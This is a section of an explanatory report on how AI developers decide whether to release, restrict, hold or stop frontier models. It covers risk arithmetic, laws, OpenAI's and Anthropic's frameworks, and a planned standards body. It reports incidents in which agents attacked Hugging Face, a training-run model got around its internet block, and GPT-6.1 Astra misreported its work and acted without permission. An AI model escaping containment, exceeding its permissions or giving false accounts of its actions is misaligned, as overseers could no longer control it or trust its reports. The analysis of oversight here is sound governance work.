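The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence can't settle the matter, as when the estimated risk ranges from 1.5 to 15 and the limit is 2. The developer has to hold the model back if it must show that the risk is below the limit, but can release it if objectors must show that the risk is above it. The blogger thezvi quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and tries to minimise incidents, whereas outsiders expect a company to train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. For his part, thezvi would accept some interference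 if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so, but not if the damage had no upper limit. This is a sensible way to divide the burden, because money can make up for a broken website but not for a pandemic.

Someone must also have the power to say no. At OpenAI, internal safety leaders in the Safety Advisory Group recommend what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership reject these recommendations, so the group's objection doesn't stop a release by itself. A committee of the board oversees the decisions. thezvi would prefer many people at different levels to have a veto, including the board and technical staff.

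Giving more people a veto stops more unsafe models but also blocks more safe ones. Suppose five people each have a veto, and each would wrongly block 10% of safe models and wrongly approve 30% of unsafe ones. If they judge independently, the group would block 41% of safe models and approve only 0.24% of unsafe ones. But reviewers who read the same report and work for the same managers tend to make the same mistakes, just as safeguards tend to fail together.

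Courts can also block a model. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails that a third party had approved.

Finally, the rule has to list what reopens a decision. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. It reassesses a model covered by European law if, for example, further training changes the model's abilities, new uses increase the risk, or a serious incident occurs. It also considers every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The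 last exception is risky because people may keep using the old model after the new one comes out.

### Go, restrict, hold or stop

A go decision covers only the use, safeguards and form of release in the assessment. A go decision with restrictions allows a more limited release, such as one to a few vetted customers or without certain functions. A hold postpones the decision until the developer has better safeguards or evidence, and a stop means the developer ends that training run or abandons that model.

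A hold needs a stated condition for ending it. Without one, it can end as soon as the pressure to resume is strong enough, and outsiders can't tell whether anything has become safer. The developer also has to specify what the hold covers, since a developer that holds back a release may still let its employees use the model every day.

### Deciding the illustrative example

The table applies the British guideline to central estimates for the illustrative attack. The flawed assessment in the last two rows omits a way around every safeguard, so attacks succeed 0.05 times a year, or 500 times in 10,000 years.

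| Situation | Successful attacks in 10,000 years | Within the limit of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards fail independently | 1.5 | Yes |
| The model's safeguard and the account checks share a tenth of their failures | 2.7 | No |
| As above, with a further independent safeguard that fails 30% of the time | 0.8 | Yes |
| As above, with a 1% chance that the assessment is flawed | 5.8 | No |
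| As above, but with a 0.24% chance of a flaw | 2.0 | Just |

To find the largest acceptable chance of a flaw, $f$, one sets the total risk equal to the limit:

$$(1 - f) \times 0.81 + f \times 500 = 2$$

This gives an $f$ of about 0.0024, or 0.24%.

Another safeguard would hardly help. One that stopped nine attacks in ten would cut the calculated frequency from 0.8 to 0.08, but with a 1% chance of a flaw the total would still be about 5.1. Even if the calculated frequency were zero, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 0.4%.

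Better evidence would help much more. Suppose a second team reaches the same estimate using a different argument, which also has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the two arguments share a tenth of their flaws. The chance that both are flawed is then about 0.11%, and the total falls to about 1.4. The model passes as long as the arguments share less than about 23% of their flaws. The developer would still need the extra safeguard, because without it the frequency would be 2.7 even if the assessment were certain to be sound.

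These figures assume that the unknown flaw also defeats the new safeguard. If the safeguard still stopped 70% of attacks despite the flaw, the total would be about 2.3, only slightly over the limit. This is a reason to look for measures that work even when the assessors have misunderstood the danger.

Restricting access is one such measure. Suppose the developer does without the extra safeguard and the second team, but offers the model only to a few vetted organisations, which cuts attempts by capable groups from 0.3 a year to 0.03. Both parts of the risk fall tenfold, and the total is about 0.8 in 10,000 years, including the 1% chance of a flaw. Even if the model's safeguard and the account checks always failed together, the total would be just under 2 in 10,000 years. On these invented numbers, the developer should release the model with restricted access now and delay the general release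 until it has both the extra safeguard and better evidence. The weak point in this argument is the assumed tenfold cut, which depends on how well the developer vets customers and prevents theft of their accounts.

### The laws

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to a go or no-go rule in any of the laws here. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define criteria for accepting each serious risk, using measurable tiers and a safety margin that allows for the limits of their assessments. They may proceed with development, release or use only if they find the risks acceptable. But they choose the tiers and margin themselves, so the Code doesn't determine how strict their criteria are.

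California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. A developer could therefore comply with the Act while following a framework that allowed a great deal of risk, provided it described the framework honestly. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

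The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 originally went further and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable risk" was a vague standard, but a court could have used it to overrule a company's own view of what was acceptable. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach much more closely.

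### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach. The Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), explains how the company meets its legal duties.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds. A model with a High capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with a Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. OpenAI reports separately on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and assesses the residual risk, and leadership decides.

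Neither threshold is a limit on risk. OpenAI can sell a Critical model if it judges the safeguards sufficient, and the framework doesn't give a probability of harm above which they would be insufficient.

The Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to an acceptance criterion. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The framework's definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but again it states no acceptable probability for them. The company sorts abilities into three tiers for each kind of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the second tier if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date helpfully keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. The tiers for loss of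 control are mostly exploratory, and there are none yet for harmful manipulation.

If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, as it has done in the past. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI has no equally clear rule for doubts about safeguards, although the calculation above shows how much such doubts can matter. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. This lets assessors use evidence that test scores don't capture, but two careful assessors could reach different verdicts from the same results.

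OpenAI is also changing the rules while its models are reaching the thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Much of the framework dates from 2023, so OpenAI had good reason to update it. But a threshold protects against motivated reasoning only if the company can't move it when a model reaches it, so readers will need to compare the new version with the old one line by line.

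### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing plans and risk reports, such as the one from August.

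The main argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make the public safer. Suppose that groups attempting the attack with Anthropic's model would succeed 1.5 times in 10,000 years, and that a rival's model, with weaker safeguards, would let them succeed twice as often. If Anthropic withheld its model and 90% of the groups switched to the rival's, successful attacks would rise to 2.7 over the same period. In this example, a pause would increase the danger if more than half of the groups switched. A careful company that paused could also lose the money and influence it needs to do safety research or press for regulation. And a promise that managers expect to break under pressure may be worse than none, because the public relies on it.

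The case against the change is that a limit barely constrains a company if it depends on what rivals do. The company judges for itself how far ahead it is and how many users would switch, and it profits if it concludes that pausing is pointless. If every developer reasons this way, none will pause, even if all would prefer to. An unconditional pledge by one company might have made it easier for others to follow.

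The argument about rivals is fairly strong for misuse of a released model, because criminals can use a competitor's product instead. It is much weaker for harm from a model escaping its developer's computers, because a competitor's model doesn't make that escape less harmful. A company could therefore keep an unconditional pledge to pause for dangers that arise inside its own laboratory, and consider competitors only for misuse.

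OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which lasted about two weeks and 11 days, are some evidence that a company can briefly stop on its own without losing its place in the market. They don't show whether it could do so for a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the industry to slow down together. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), his plan has three parts, and Anthropic has committed on its own only to the first, which gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. That will help outsiders check its assessments, but it doesn't restore the promise to act on them.

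### Four decisions at OpenAI in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI made four decisions that together cover every outcome from release to abandonment:

| Date | Decision | Ground that OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| Late July to August | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's cyber abilities |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber features | Stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level |
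| 20 September to 1 October | Stopped training and tool use for its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception, and more actions without permission |

The August pause was partly a response to a threshold set in advance in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements.

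The wider pause in reinforcement learning was a judgement made at the time, since none of the published thresholds specified a two-week pause after an escape. The discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face triggered the pause, which Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates to late July, before the warning about Astra. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold to establish "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

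The pause led to an OpenAI rule for later alerts. Help Net Security reports that if an alert suggests a model has probably broken an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. The monitoring behind the rule adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

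OpenAI used a preset threshold to determine what kind of safeguards it needed to release Astra, and relied on judgement to decide whether they were good enough. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the model's release and stronger protections against harmful cyber use.

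OpenAI decided to go ahead with restrictions, limiting access to the most powerful cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work on fixing security flaws. From tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also believed that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the incident, and it had since strengthened them. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns one attack that OpenAI already understood. There is no published limit on how often the new safeguards could fail before OpenAI would have held the model back, so an outsider can confirm that it followed its procedure but not that the remaining risk was acceptable.

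The September stop began when a model in training, which was meant to have no access to the live internet, found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did detect the access. OpenAI stopped that run for good, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

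Because the safety case stated its assumptions in advance, OpenAI could see immediately that it no longer had grounds to continue. It still had to decide how much to stop, and it stopped much more than that one run required, even though it considered the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones. This was cautious, since other runs might have relied on the same network controls.

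The rule for pausing promptly worked less well. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and people were then unsure whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule from August appears to have applied to this run, in which case the staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI also announced in advance that it would end the stop once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The first condition depends on a result, but OpenAI could have met the second, as worded, just by doing the tests, whatever the testers found.

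Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the tests found unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The testers, who were AI agents, found no simple way to reach the internet without being detected. OpenAI accepts that future models may find one, and has made continuous security testing a condition for authorising new training. Its earlier improvements had not been enough, as Kahn points out, so it was sensible not to treat the new ones as final.

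GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of judgement. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI abandoned the release but hopes to train the same underlying model further.

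The comparison with the previous model resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the old one. It would make a good criterion, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it as one before the decision. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracks biological, cyber and self-improvement abilities, not honesty with users, so its thresholds would not have blocked the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. In November, OpenAI instead cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding a model back until it meets the company's safety standards. Both explanations can be true, but safety and commercial interest both favored holding this model back, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety staff objected to a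 model that customers liked.

In all four cases, OpenAI used judgement to decide whether the residual risk was acceptable, instead of comparing it with a numerical limit. On at least two occasions, that judgement led it to be more cautious than its published thresholds required, so the lack of a limit doesn't always favour release, but it does prevent outsiders from predicting the next decision.

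### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a more formal process, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case like those used in other dangerous industries. But OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that developers didn't design.

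The guidelines have three parts. The technical part covers training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it. In the operational part, staff would carry out a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that the project has failed and explain why, and would record any dissent. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. The last part covers investigating incidents.

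Some of the proposals specify conditions for stopping a run. The Indian Express reports that developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block further training if the rate reached a set level. If models always behaved well in the tests they recognised, and a developer blocked any model that recognised more than 20% of them, the true rate of misbehaviour could be at most 1.25 times the observed one. Such a limit would keep test results meaningful, provided the developer could measure how many tests a model recognises. Developers would also keep uneditable records of what agents did, and an urgent alert would automatically pause the run while a person investigated.

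thezvi thinks the full list would be a large improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about an approach that relies on listing the remaining risks, since the most dangerous one may not be on the list. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up. That would give assessors many more events to learn from. If one attempt in a hundred gets through, a developer that records only successes throws away 99% of its evidence about how often the model tries.

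The proposal partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI developers begin their safety cases when the model is finished. A review before or during reinforcement learning still lets the developer change the tasks, rewards and containment. But by then the developer has usually trained the underlying model on a huge collection of text, so the decisions about that data have already been made. The guidelines also don't cover internal use or public release.

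OpenAI reported that by 18 November it had also introduced safety cases and begun requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It said these requirements were slowing releases. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, which leaves open how often it will. A review at each stage is valuable mainly because it gives someone a fixed occasion to say no. But the three people who would approve a training run are all senior employees of the company that wants to carry it out.

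### The planned standards body

An outside body could set a common limit and check whether companies keep to it. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, which oversees brokers.

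The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to ETV Bharat, it would turn their public safety commitments into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders. They had not decided whether the group should assess models itself. If it only writes benchmarks, each company will still judge its own model against them.

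The plan also leaves out government oversight, although the companies had first wanted a federal overseer, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. A body that the developers run and pay for would be faster to set up, and insiders doubt that the existing federal testing centre has enough expertise or money. But in Newman and colleagues' view, industry groups can't count as independent, and this body would have the same weakness.

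Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. If even one company stayed out and ignored a common limit, the limit could loosen for those that joined, because under its Preparedness Framework OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.
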